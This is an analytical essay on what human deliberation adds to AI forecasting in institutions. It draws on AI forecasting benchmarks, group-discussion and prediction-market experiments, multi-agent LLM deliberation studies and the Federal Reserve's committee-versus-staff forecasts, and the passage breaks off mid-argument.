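# What deliberation provides that prediction cannot, for aligning AI-advised institutions

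## What is the difference between predicting and deliberating, and what does an institution need from each?

Deliberation is the exchange and weighing of reasons among people before they make a decision for which they share responsibility. A jury deliberates when its members argue over a verdict, and a town council does so when it hears and answers objections to a road scheme before voting. A forecast is a probability that someone gives to an event, such as a 30% chance that a river floods before 2030. After 2030, anyone can score the forecast against what happened. Public bodies have always needed both deliberation and forecasts. A finance ministry, for example, uses revenue forecasts when it argues about spending.

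Political theorists known as deliberative democrats hold that a law gets its authority from reasoned discussion among free and equal citizens or their representatives, not from votes alone. Joseph Bessette usually gets credit for coining the term "deliberative democracy" in a 1980 work, and the idea became its own field in the 1990s.

Accurate forecasts used to be scarce. An institution that wanted the best available probability had to hire superforecasters, people with a record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that such a team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. AI systems now answer the same kind of question on request. The top fifteen prize winners in an autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting bots spent about $1.40 a question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026: what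 11 analyses say*, a synthesis by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

An AI-advised institution has authority over others and bases its decisions partly on forecasts, analysis or recommendations from AI. Such institutions existed before chatbots. Justice systems have used AI to predict reoffending for more than fifteen years, according to the philosopher Daniel Villiger in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026). Central banks are a newer example. EconoTimes reported in *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) that a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank forecast quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's own economists.

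An institution is aligned if its decisions serve the people it acts for and remain answerable to them. It can meet one condition without the other. For example, a well-advised governor whom nobody can question or remove might serve a province well for years without being answerable to its people.

### The parts of a decision

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, makes it fairly easy to see which part of a decision a forecast can fill. Villiger sets out the procedure. Take one of the available options, list the outcomes it could lead to, and judge how much each outcome is worth. Estimate how likely each outcome is, multiply worth by probability, and add up the products. Then do the same for every other option and pick the one with the largest total. As a rule:

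> choose the act a with the highest sum over outcomes o of p(o given a) × u(o)

Here p(o given a) is the probability of outcome o if the institution does a, and u(o) is the value of that outcome. A forecaster supplies p, but the list of acts and the values u have to come from somewhere else. Robin Hanson's proposal of futarchy would base a whole constitution on this division, with voters choosing goals and betting markets choosing the policies expected to reach them.

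One person deciding where to live can at least use her own u. A town has several thousand residents, each with their own u, and the formula does not determine whose to use, how to combine them, or who has the right to do the calculation and act on the result. The best-known rivals to expected utility theory require a further judgement about how much extra weight to give bad outcomes, which forecasters cannot supply either.

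Suppose a town council is choosing between two flood plans. It can build a wall, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach that would displace 200 households. Or it can relocate the lowest-lying streets, which removes the danger but is certain to displace 60 households. Suppose also that no existing evidence could improve these forecasts.

Counting heads favours the wall, since 10% of 200 is 20 expected displacements against 60. But fleeing a flood at night is a different thing from a move planned two years ahead with compensation. Score a planned move at −1 for each household and a displacement by flood at −w, so that w is the number of planned moves that would be as bad as one flood displacement. The two plans then come out as follows:

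- Wall: 0.1 × 200 × (−w) = −20w
- Relocation: 60 × (−1) = −60

The wall is better when 20w is less than 60, or when w is below 3. A resident who thinks a flood displacement is twice as bad as a planned move should want the wall, and one who thinks it is five times as bad should want relocation, even if they agree on every fact about the river.

The residents' choices depend a good deal on the forecast. If the chance of a breach were 20%, the threshold would fall to 1.5, and the resident with w at 2 would change sides. If the chance were 5%, the threshold would rise to 6, and both residents would want the wall. So a good forecast can end a dispute when everyone's w lies on the same side of the threshold, which is probably the case on many routine questions. The dispute remains when some people's w is above the threshold and other people's is below it.

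No forecast gives w, even if the crude category of "displacement" is broken down into specific outcomes. Forecasters can estimate how long a flooded family spends in temporary housing, how many people become depressed, and how many old neighbours lose touch after a planned move. These estimates are useful and might well bring the residents closer to agreement. But somebody still has to weigh a year in temporary housing against the loss of a street where a family has lived for four generations.

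The forecast also covers only the acts that someone asked the forecaster about. A resident might propose raising the houses on stilts, or paying farmers upstream to let their meadows flood, and a forecaster could then attach probabilities to the outcomes within the hour. Villiger notes that a language model may also suggest options that people had not identified, much as AI systems now suggest candidate drugs. Missing options are therefore a limit of forecasting, which other uses of AI may partly overcome. Whether the town could live with a suggested option again depends on u.

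Even if every resident agreed on w = 4, so that relocation won by 60 to 80, sixty households would still have to leave their homes, some against their will, for a plan that spares others. The sum also doesn't show whether the council, the county or a majority of the neighbours has the right to make them go.

### Events, preferences and the results of deliberation

So far "prediction" has meant the prediction of events, such as a breach. AI systems may also predict preferences, estimating what people want, or would choose, without asking them to decide. Streaming services do this whenever they rank films for a subscriber. Villiger observes that preference prediction lets a person skip the calculation of outcomes and probabilities and learn directly which option presumably ranks highest. In the flood case, a model might estimate from surveys and past votes that 58% of residents prefer the wall.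 Such an estimate might supply w, or at least its practical effect, without a meeting, but Villiger cautions that data on the value of an outcome often do not exist, above all for choices whose results the chooser cannot know in advance. Leaving the place where one has always lived may be such a choice.

Predicting the outcome of a deliberation goes further than predicting what the residents want today. It means predicting what they would recommend after hearing the engineers, the insurers and each other, which may be different. Some researchers now try to simulate such discussions with AI.

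These kinds of prediction differ in how they can be checked. We can check a forecast of a breach by watching what the river does. We can test a prediction about preferences with a survey or a vote, though people may dispute the wording. To check a prediction about a deliberation, someone has to hold the deliberation, which the prediction was meant to make unnecessary. Nearly all the evidence that AI predicts as well as the best people comes from forecasts of events, such as the breach.

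### How accurate AI forecasts are

An AI forecaster is usually a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", which Alexander describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) as a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process. Its accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome over many questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

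The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that this means forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second doesn't depend on p. Even the town's perfect forecaster, who correctly puts the chance of the breach at 10%, therefore has an expected score of 0.09.

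That second term is also why a low score can mislead. If one event in twenty happens across a set of questions, someone who answers 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any single question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this point, so it compares AI forecasts with base rates on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Comparing forecasters on the same or equally hard questions is more informative than looking at a score alone.

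The best-known comparison with elite humans is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, and a straight-line projection put parity in November 2026. Four months before that date, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, and has several models forecast before another model reviews their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median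 forecast on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

Good Judgment objected within days in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024. The firm has an obvious interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the complaint is correct, and the institute had listed it among its own caveats. Good Judgment adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas its teams discuss and revise theirs. Human forecasters have also had two years of better AI tools since then, and a 2024 baseline will not reflect any gains from them. An earlier experiment that Metaculus cites in its synthesis found that people with an AI assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate.

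Good Judgment also complains about forecasters copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster a recent price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), examined this using the benchmark's published data. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so the finding does not favour either side.

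ForecastBench now reports results on the Brier Index, where 50% is coin-flip guessing and 100% is perfect foresight, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains. Dominus found that the benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 on market questions when they were given the market price and 51.5 when they were not. Some of an institution's questions, such as those about a small town's flood wall, have no betting market. The lower score is a pessimistic guide to these questions because the baseline models work without the news searches that the best systems make. Still, parity on questions with a market price is weaker evidence of what an institution can expect on questions without one.

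The institute has announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a more recent human result. On the eve of the November elections, the firm's forecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. If the undecided Alaska race went the other way, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. This suggests skilled people can still add something to a market price. The comparison included no AI system, and the firm did its own scoring.

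Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by having humans and bots answer the same live questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, pooled ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, and compared the teams on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 a year earlier. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead then shrank to 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. People did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

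The best AI systems are about level with the best human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers, and the trend favours AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) abandons the position he took a year earlier, that language models could not compete with top forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results also support his new view.

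Most tournament questions are about the plain probability of an event, whereas the decision rule uses p(o given a), the probability of an outcome if the institution acts in a certain way. For institutions, this may be the most important gap between the tests and the rule. Alexander, relaying conversations with the institute's staff, writes that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and that the staff believe these systems still trail top superforecasters on them. A new benchmark is in preparation.

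A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead a council deciding whether to build a flood wall. Towns tend to build walls where the water has been rising, so flooding may be more likely in towns with walls, even though the walls don't cause it. The council needs a causal forecast of what would happen to its own town, with its own river, if it built the wall and all else stayed the same. A real town can't try both options and compare the results, so the institute's researchers are testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch the result.

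### What people claim for deliberation

Even so, it is risky to rest the case for deliberation on the weakness of AI forecasts, because the forecasts are improving and the case would weaken as they did. The stronger claims concern the parts of the flood decision that remained undecided even with perfect forecasts.

One claim is about legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions. On this view, people who share responsibility for the result owe the sixty households reasons and a chance to answer them. The claim needs care because researchers mostly measure perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a body has that right, and that belief can be mistaken. An elected mayor might also have the right to decide without much discussion.

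Another is value discovery, which means finding out or forming a view of what matters and how to weigh it. Few residents have a figure for w in mind. They may arrive at one only after a neighbour describes the last flood, or after somebody asks what they would accept for their own house. If they already have stable values, a well-made survey would find them at far lower cost, so the case for deliberation here depends heavily on whether discussion uncovers preferences, improves them or merely changes them.

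The remaining function is error correction, which means noticing that a decision, a forecast or a goal was wrong, and changing it. Scoring rules work very well for correcting forecasts, but they don't measure whether a goal is right. If the council had told its forecasters to minimise the number of displaced households, regardless of how the households lost their homes, every forecast could have earned an excellent Brier score while the town built the wrong defence. The council would have discovered the mistake only if someone able to see it had a way to object and the council had to listen.

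## Do groups that talk judge facts better than polls, markets or models?

A simpler defence of deliberation is that people get the facts right more often when they talk a question over, because one of them knows something the others don't or notices a mistake in their reasoning. This defence doesn't depend on values or legitimacy, so if it were generally true, a council would have good reason to meet even over a purely factual question, such as how likely the flood wall is to be breached.

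The test is whether a group that talks does better than the average of the same people's separate answers. Such averages are often surprisingly accurate. In *Group Judgments* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a country fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Averaging fails when almost everyone is ignorant or errs in the same direction. When Sunstein asked colleagues for the weight of a space shuttle's fuel, the median answer was 200,000 pounds, but the correct figure is four million.

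Sunstein's review of the experiments found no systematic evidence that talking groups usually combine what their members know. On questions with definite answers, groups do about as well as their average member or slightly better, but worse than their best member. In a 1938 study, 1,200 people answered true-false questions alone and then in groups of four to six. Individuals were right 62% of the time and groups 66%. Groups followed their initial majority in 79% of cases when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. Discussion reliably makes people agree more and feel surer of their answer, even when the answer is wrong.

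### Why talking groups go wrong

Sunstein blames two pressures to keep quiet, the sense that others know better and the fear of disapproval. If five colleagues all believe something, that is evidence for it, so a sixth who defers to them and says nothing may be reasoning well, but the group still loses whatever she knew.

Groups amplify errors that most of their members already make. Many people commit the conjunction error, judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Groups commit it more often than individuals when most individuals are prone to it, and less often when few are. Juries also tend to magnify the effect of misleading pretrial publicity. Discussion works better against errors that differ from person to person. For example, people tend to think their own tastes are typical, and talking with people whose tastes differ soon corrects them.

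Groups also polarize, meaning that members end up further in the direction they were already leaning. If the median member rates the chance of a terrorist attack at 6 on a scale from 0 to 8, the group will usually settle on 7. Most of the arguments favour the side that most members already prefer, so each member hears new reasons for it. Political views shift this way too. On a factual question, the shift improves the answer if the group was leaning towards the truth and worsens it otherwise.

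### How a cascade starts

In a cascade, people copy those who spoke before them, and their own information never reaches the group. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in the laboratory with two urns. Urn A held two white balls and one dark, and urn B held two dark and one white. The experimenters picked an urn without saying which. Each player in turn drew a ball, looked at it privately, put it back and guessed aloud which urn it came from.

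Suppose that the urn is B and that both urns were equally likely at the start. The first player happens to draw a white ball and announces A. The second also draws white and announces A. The third draws a dark ball, but he can work out what the others probably saw, so he has evidence of two white balls and one dark. The probability of urn A is then:

> (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3

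He should announce A, even though his own draw suggests otherwise. The fourth player learns nothing from this announcement, because the third would have said A whichever colour he drew. She is therefore in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her. If the first two draws are misleading, which happens in one round out of nine, the whole line is misled.

In a real round that Sunstein reproduces, the first two players drew white balls and the next four drew dark ones, but all six announced A. If they had pooled their draws, the odds would have been four to one in favour of B, which was correct.

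Cascades appeared in over 71% of rounds in the original experiment. In a later version, the experimenters paid players 75 cents for agreeing with the majority and 25 cents for being right, and cascades appeared in 96.7% of rounds. When they instead paid everyone if the majority was right, 92% of announcements matched the player's own draw. A committee whose junior members depend on the chair for promotion is probably closer to the version that paid for agreement.

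### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a correct answer that a group could reach only by combining what its members separately know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four people must choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready; that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers; and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, though there is still a driveway.

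Each person also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, so the group should choose North Hill. But the facts everyone has make North Hill look like the worst option, and nobody has been told that the others hold different facts. On three tasks of this type, 12.5% of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. Discussion closed only about half the gap between people with some of the facts and people with all of them.

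Discussion can also make a group's judgment worse. In a 1985 experiment that Sunstein describes, groups of four chose among three political candidates, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When members held most of the information in common, support for the best candidate rose from 67% before discussion to 85% after it. When they held only a third of it in common, and that third favoured the weaker candidates, support for the best candidate was below 25% before discussion and fell further after it.

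Groups discuss shared facts more partly because more members can bring them up. Suppose that each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76% of the time. Social pressure widens the gap, since people rate a speaker as more competent when she tells them what they already know, and low-status members become reluctant to repeat a point that nobody else recognises. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spent much more time on common information than on unique information and were significantly less likely to find the right answer when the facts were scattered among members.

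### Meetings against markets

A prediction market might avoid these problems, because a trader can profit from what she knows without having to contradict anyone to their face. Sunstein (2006), in *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)*, argues on these grounds that markets often produce accurate results where deliberation fails.

Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran (2007) directly compared group discussion with prediction markets in *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems*. They asked 24 groups of four students to forecast what percentage of the college population would choose each of five mobile phones. Twelve groups talked until they agreed on a set of estimates. In the other twelve, members took turns trading shares that paid $1 for each percentage point a phone won. The phones were not yet on sale, so the study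 used an online survey of 134 people as the right answer.

Both methods ranked all five phones correctly when their estimates were averaged over twelve groups. But estimates varied much more among the talking groups, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points compared with 3.2 for the trading groups. This variation matters because a firm normally holds only one meeting. The trading groups missed the survey figures by 2.87 points on average, about half the error of the talking groups.

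The design may explain some of the traders' consistency. Every phone started at a price of $20, its value if all five phones split the market equally. If nobody had traded, the markets would have shown no variation and missed the survey results by about 4.9 points. The traders improved on that starting point and the talkers apparently did slightly worse than it, but the survey's margins of error ran from 5.6 to 7.7 points. A reader of *Talking Versus Trading*, a post about the experiment on the blog Overcoming Bias, pointed out that each talking group competed for prizes against eleven others and each trader against only three, which may have encouraged the talkers to gamble on extreme estimates. The traders could also talk to each other, so the experiment compared meetings with markets that allowed some discussion.

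A talking group's error rose with the error of its leader, the member the others named as most influential, and had no clear relation to the members' average error. Members corrected each other's mistakes but mostly followed the leader's. The exception was a group whose leader had made the worst estimates of anyone in the experiment, errors the others could hardly miss.

### Where discussion wins

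Groups that talk do far better than people working alone on some problems. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in which four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose E and 4. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle of this kind in 1998, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

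In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber draw on results like this to support their argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. Someone thinking alone finds a reason for her first hunch and stops there, while people with no attachment to it look for the flaw. If the theory is right, experiments on solitary thinkers underestimate human reasoning, and people should reason best in a good argument with others who disagree.

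The theory is plausible, but the Wason task is a very favourable case for it, because a student who sees why the 7 matters can show the others in a sentence. Council members who disagree about whether the chance of a breach is 10% or 15% have no such quick way to show who is right.

Forecasting tournaments, which use real political events instead of puzzles, are a harder test. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned Good Judgment Project volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams, and the teams were more accurate. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that ordinary teams beat the averaged crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. The last figure reflects talent as well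 as teamwork, but the random assignment in the 2014 study is good evidence that collaboration itself helped. Team members debated on a shared page but each submitted their own probability, so no one had to give way to reach agreement.

Joaquín Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, and then groups of five discussed the question and agreed on a number. The average of four group answers, from twenty people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. A loud member could mislead one group, but the groups could not hear each other, so her mistake affected only that group's answer, and averaging reduced its effect.

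### What separates success from failure

The experiments' results conflict less than they first appear to. Groups do well when members can recognise a right answer once someone states it. Even believing that such an answer exists seems to help. In one study that Sunstein cites, groups solving a murder mystery did much better when the experimenters said that the clues were sufficient to determine the culprit than when they asked who was most likely to be guilty. Telling members that the clues were sufficient led them to look for evidence instead of agreement.

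Groups also need members who know different things, or they learn little by talking. Hidden profiles are therefore a particular problem for defenders of deliberation, because the groups with the most to gain from talking are the ones likely to leave the crucial facts unsaid. Telling members in advance who has which expertise helps a little. Devil's advocates help less than sincere dissenters, because listeners discount an objection that the speaker doesn't believe.

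It also helps if people commit to an estimate before they hear anyone else's. In the Delphi method, participants give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' estimates and preferably their reasons, and revise over several rounds before someone averages the results. Sunstein reports that Delphi has been more accurate than open discussion in several settings, although open discussion did better on general almanac questions. The mathematics of independent judgements also supports early commitment, since errors cancel out only when people do not all make the same ones.

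### AI agents that deliberate

Researchers can test these conditions more cleanly with AI agents, because they can copy an agent exactly and control everything it reads. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 tournament questions to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Deliberating reduced log loss, a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, by about 4% when the three models came from different companies and had the same information, but it did not help groups made up of three copies of one model.

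In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the Eiffel Tower procedure for three small models from different companies. On 31 of 44 questions about the 2026 football World Cup, the averaged forecasts of groups that had talked beat the average of separate forecasts. The group forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's prices, even though the models had no access to news. But Google's model alone did better than the groups. The best model differed from task to task, so the researchers recommend a mixed group for anyone who can't tell in advance which model will be best. An institution that asks the same kind of question every month could often tell from past scores.

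Giving copies of one model different evidence may substitute for using different models. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 Polymarket questions. They gave the most relevant half to all three copies of a model and divided the rest among them. After the copies exchanged forecasts and reasons, their Brier score improved from 0.206 to 0.178. When every copy read everything, the score after discussion was 0.193. When the copies exchanged numbers without reasons, it was 0.211, so the improvement depended on the reasons. A third round made the forecasts worse.

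The best score, 0.178, probably overstates how well the method works. Its average over three runs was 0.189, hardly better than letting every copy read everything. The gain from discussion itself looks more reliable because it also appeared with two other models, though it was very small with one of them.

AI groups also do badly on hidden profiles. Li, Naito and Shirado tested fifteen models on 65 tasks like the evacuation. Groups with the facts scattered among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The groups failed because their members didn't share what they knew. When the researchers made each agent disclose everything at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a subset of tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Accuracy rose to 80% under a milder rule, which required each agent to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason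 why the leading option might be wrong before anyone voted. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Pressure to agree seems to make AI groups less accurate too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that panels of AI judges were least accurate when they had to reach a consensus after hearing a debate. Combining their separate verdicts worked better.

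### How far accuracy can justify deliberation

An institution now has little reason to hold a meeting for the sake of accuracy when a factual question has a clear answer and plenty of written evidence. Discussion has improved forecasts, mostly by modest amounts, and AI agents can get some of the same benefit by discussing the question among themselves. The experiment with divided evidence cost about $12 for 375 questions, or roughly three cents each. A town council that talks for an evening would have to improve the forecast a good deal to justify the extra expense, and it might well make the forecast worse if the mayor speaks first.

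People still know things that are missing from the data models can use. A resident may have noticed that the culvert under the mill road has been blocked since spring, and the flood forecast will be wrong until she tells someone. A public meeting could bring this out, but the hidden-profile experiments suggest that meetings do so unreliably, especially if she is shy or the engineers sound certain. An interviewer or an anonymous form might do better. So if the council wants accuracy, it has a strong reason to ask residents what they know and a weaker reason to have them deliberate.

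The better argument that deliberation improves accuracy is that it helps catch mistakes. If an engineer can show that the forecasters used data from the wrong river gauge, everyone will recognise the mistake, and a group of people with different interests is well placed to find such mistakes. But AI reviewers can look for them too, so deliberation's advantage will probably shrink as they improve.

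Sunstein anticipates that defenders of deliberation could reply that meetings were never mainly about facts. He largely sets legitimacy aside, but he expects discussions of values to suffer from the same deference and fear of disapproval. If he is right, residents who leave a meeting agreeing on how bad it is to be displaced by a flood may have learned from each other, or they may have followed the most confident person in the room.

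## What does a committee add when its staff already forecast better?

Most of the groups in those experiments met for an hour or two and did not have to face the consequences of their answers. The US Federal Reserve offers a longer test in a real institution. Its interest-rate committee receives forecasts produced with the help of hundreds of trained professionals, then discusses the same questions. A council with an excellent AI forecaster would be in much the same position, and the Fed's records are good enough for economists to check what the discussion added.

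The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year, mainly to set a target for the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. Its 19 seats belong to seven governors, whom the US president nominates and the Senate approves, and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks. Everyone joins the discussion, but only twelve vote: the governors, the president of the New York bank, and four of the other regional presidents in rotation.

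The staff finish a forecast of growth, unemployment and inflation about a week before each meeting. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes the meetings under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006. After a briefing on financial markets, the staff presented their forecast and answered questions, and then each member gave their view of the economy. A senior official then laid out several policy options without recommending one. Greenspan said what he preferred, the others responded, and the committee voted, usually unanimously or nearly so.

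Twice a year, the members also submitted their own numerical forecasts. They had the staff's forecasts when they wrote theirs, and they could revise theirs for about a week after the meeting. They could therefore have matched the staff's accuracy by copying the staff's numbers.

### How the forecasts compared

Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether the members improved on the staff's forecasts between 1979 and 2001. They estimated this equation separately for inflation, unemployment and growth:

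> X = a + bS + cP + e

X is what happened, S is the staff forecast, P is the midpoint of the members' forecasts, usually after dropping the extremes, a is a constant, and e is the remaining error. The weight c measures whether the outcome tends to be higher when the committee's forecast is higher, given what the staff predicted. If the members knew something useful that the staff had missed, c should be positive. The weights came out as follows:

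| | Staff, 1979–2001 | Committee, 1979–2001 | Staff, 1991–2001 | Committee, 1991–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.84 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | −0.81 | 1.74 |

If the staff forecast 3% inflation and the committee raised its own forecast from 3% to 4%, the full-period weights would lower the best prediction of inflation by a tenth of a percentage point. The committee's estimated weight of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.37, so on its own it doesn't rule out a modest positive weight. But a second method, which allowed for larger errors on some forecasts and for errors that persist over time, gave −0.38 with a standard error of 0.25. The committee's inflation forecasts also had a larger average squared error than the staff's, 0.89 against 0.71.

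The case against the committee is weaker on the other two variables. Its unemployment forecasts were about as accurate as the staff's, and its growth forecasts were slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two sets of growth forecasts were so similar that it was hard to estimate a separate weight for each in the regression. Even so, the weight on the committee's growth forecasts after 1991 was significantly above zero.

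A useless forecast does little harm unless the committee acts on it, so Romer and Romer also looked at interest-rate changes that the staff forecasts did not explain. When the committee forecast inflation one percentage point higher than the staff did, it tended to raise rates by about 0.3 points more than usual. This evidence is only suggestive, because the estimates were borderline statistically significant when each variable was tested separately and not significant when the variables were tested together. The committee's and staff's inflation forecasts also typically differed by only about 0.3 points, which would change rates by less than 0.1 points.

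The transcripts of three meetings give mixed evidence. In July 1979, members feared more inflation than the staff did and kept policy tight despite high unemployment. In February 1982, they disagreed with the staff again, but rapid money growth seems to have driven the decision. In February 1991, member after member called the staff too optimistic about growth, and Greenspan thought the inflation forecast too high, partly because of what companies had told him. The committee eased policy more than usual. Inflation turned out closer to the staff's forecast in the first two episodes and closer to the committee's in the third.

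Romer and Romer suggest dividing the work differently. The staff would present options with the forecast results for each, and the committee would take those forecasts as given and choose among the options.

### Whether the result holds up

*Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?* (Franses, McAleer and Legerstee, 2008) re-analysed the same 68 forecasts with a method meant to correct for measurement error in the committee's numbers. The staff still forecast inflation better. For unemployment and growth, neither the staff's nor the committee's forecast had a statistically significant weight, which makes the original claim about unemployment less secure.

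They also conclude that the committee has expertise, but their test cannot distinguish expertise from systematic error. They checked whether recent inflation, unemployment and growth help to explain the committee's forecast once the staff's is known. These figures do help, so the members were adding something systematic, but the same result would appear if the members had overreacted to last quarter's inflation.

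*The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) finds that policymakers have improved on the staff forecasts in more recent years, and more so when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. This fits the growth results after 1991. A plausible explanation is that policymakers talk to businesses all over the country, which would help most when the usual statistical patterns no longer hold.

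Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* compared the two forecasts over 2007 to 2017 and found them almost equally accurate. This can be consistent with Binder and Wetzel, because two equally accurate forecasts can each contain information the other lacks. But the errors were also highly correlated, so any gain from combining the forecasts was probably small. And the members had already seen the staff's numbers, so copying them would have produced the same accuracy.

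The members may also have had reasons to depart from the staff that had little to do with accuracy. Nunes, in *Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?*, found that the committee's forecasts leaned towards those of the White House and private forecasters. The committee departed from the staff forecast in the same direction as private forecasters more than 75% of the time. It gave these outside forecasts more weight than their past accuracy justified. Nunes notes that this is consistent with the committee's role of representing a variety of public views, and also with the common advice to average forecasts instead of trusting whichever did best in the past. The first explanation is a doubtful defence because, although the public has a good claim to have its priorities represented, it gains little from a less accurate inflation forecast.

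### A worse forecast for a better decision

The most ambitious defence of the committee is that it publishes worst-case forecasts rather than best guesses. In *A defence of the FOMC*, Ellison and Sargent (2009) argue that the members suspect the staff's model is wrong and want a policy that works tolerably well even if it is, so they plan for a worst case.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose inflation will end up 2 points above target unless the committee acts. Tightening policy by a lowers inflation by a points but costs jobs, and the total loss is (2 − a)² + a². A committee that trusts the forecast sets a = 1. A committee that distrusts it imagines an opponent who changes the forecast to 2 + v so as to do the most damage, but who pays a penalty of θv² for departing from the staff's model:

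> choose a to minimise the largest value, over v, of (2 + v − a)² + a² − θv²

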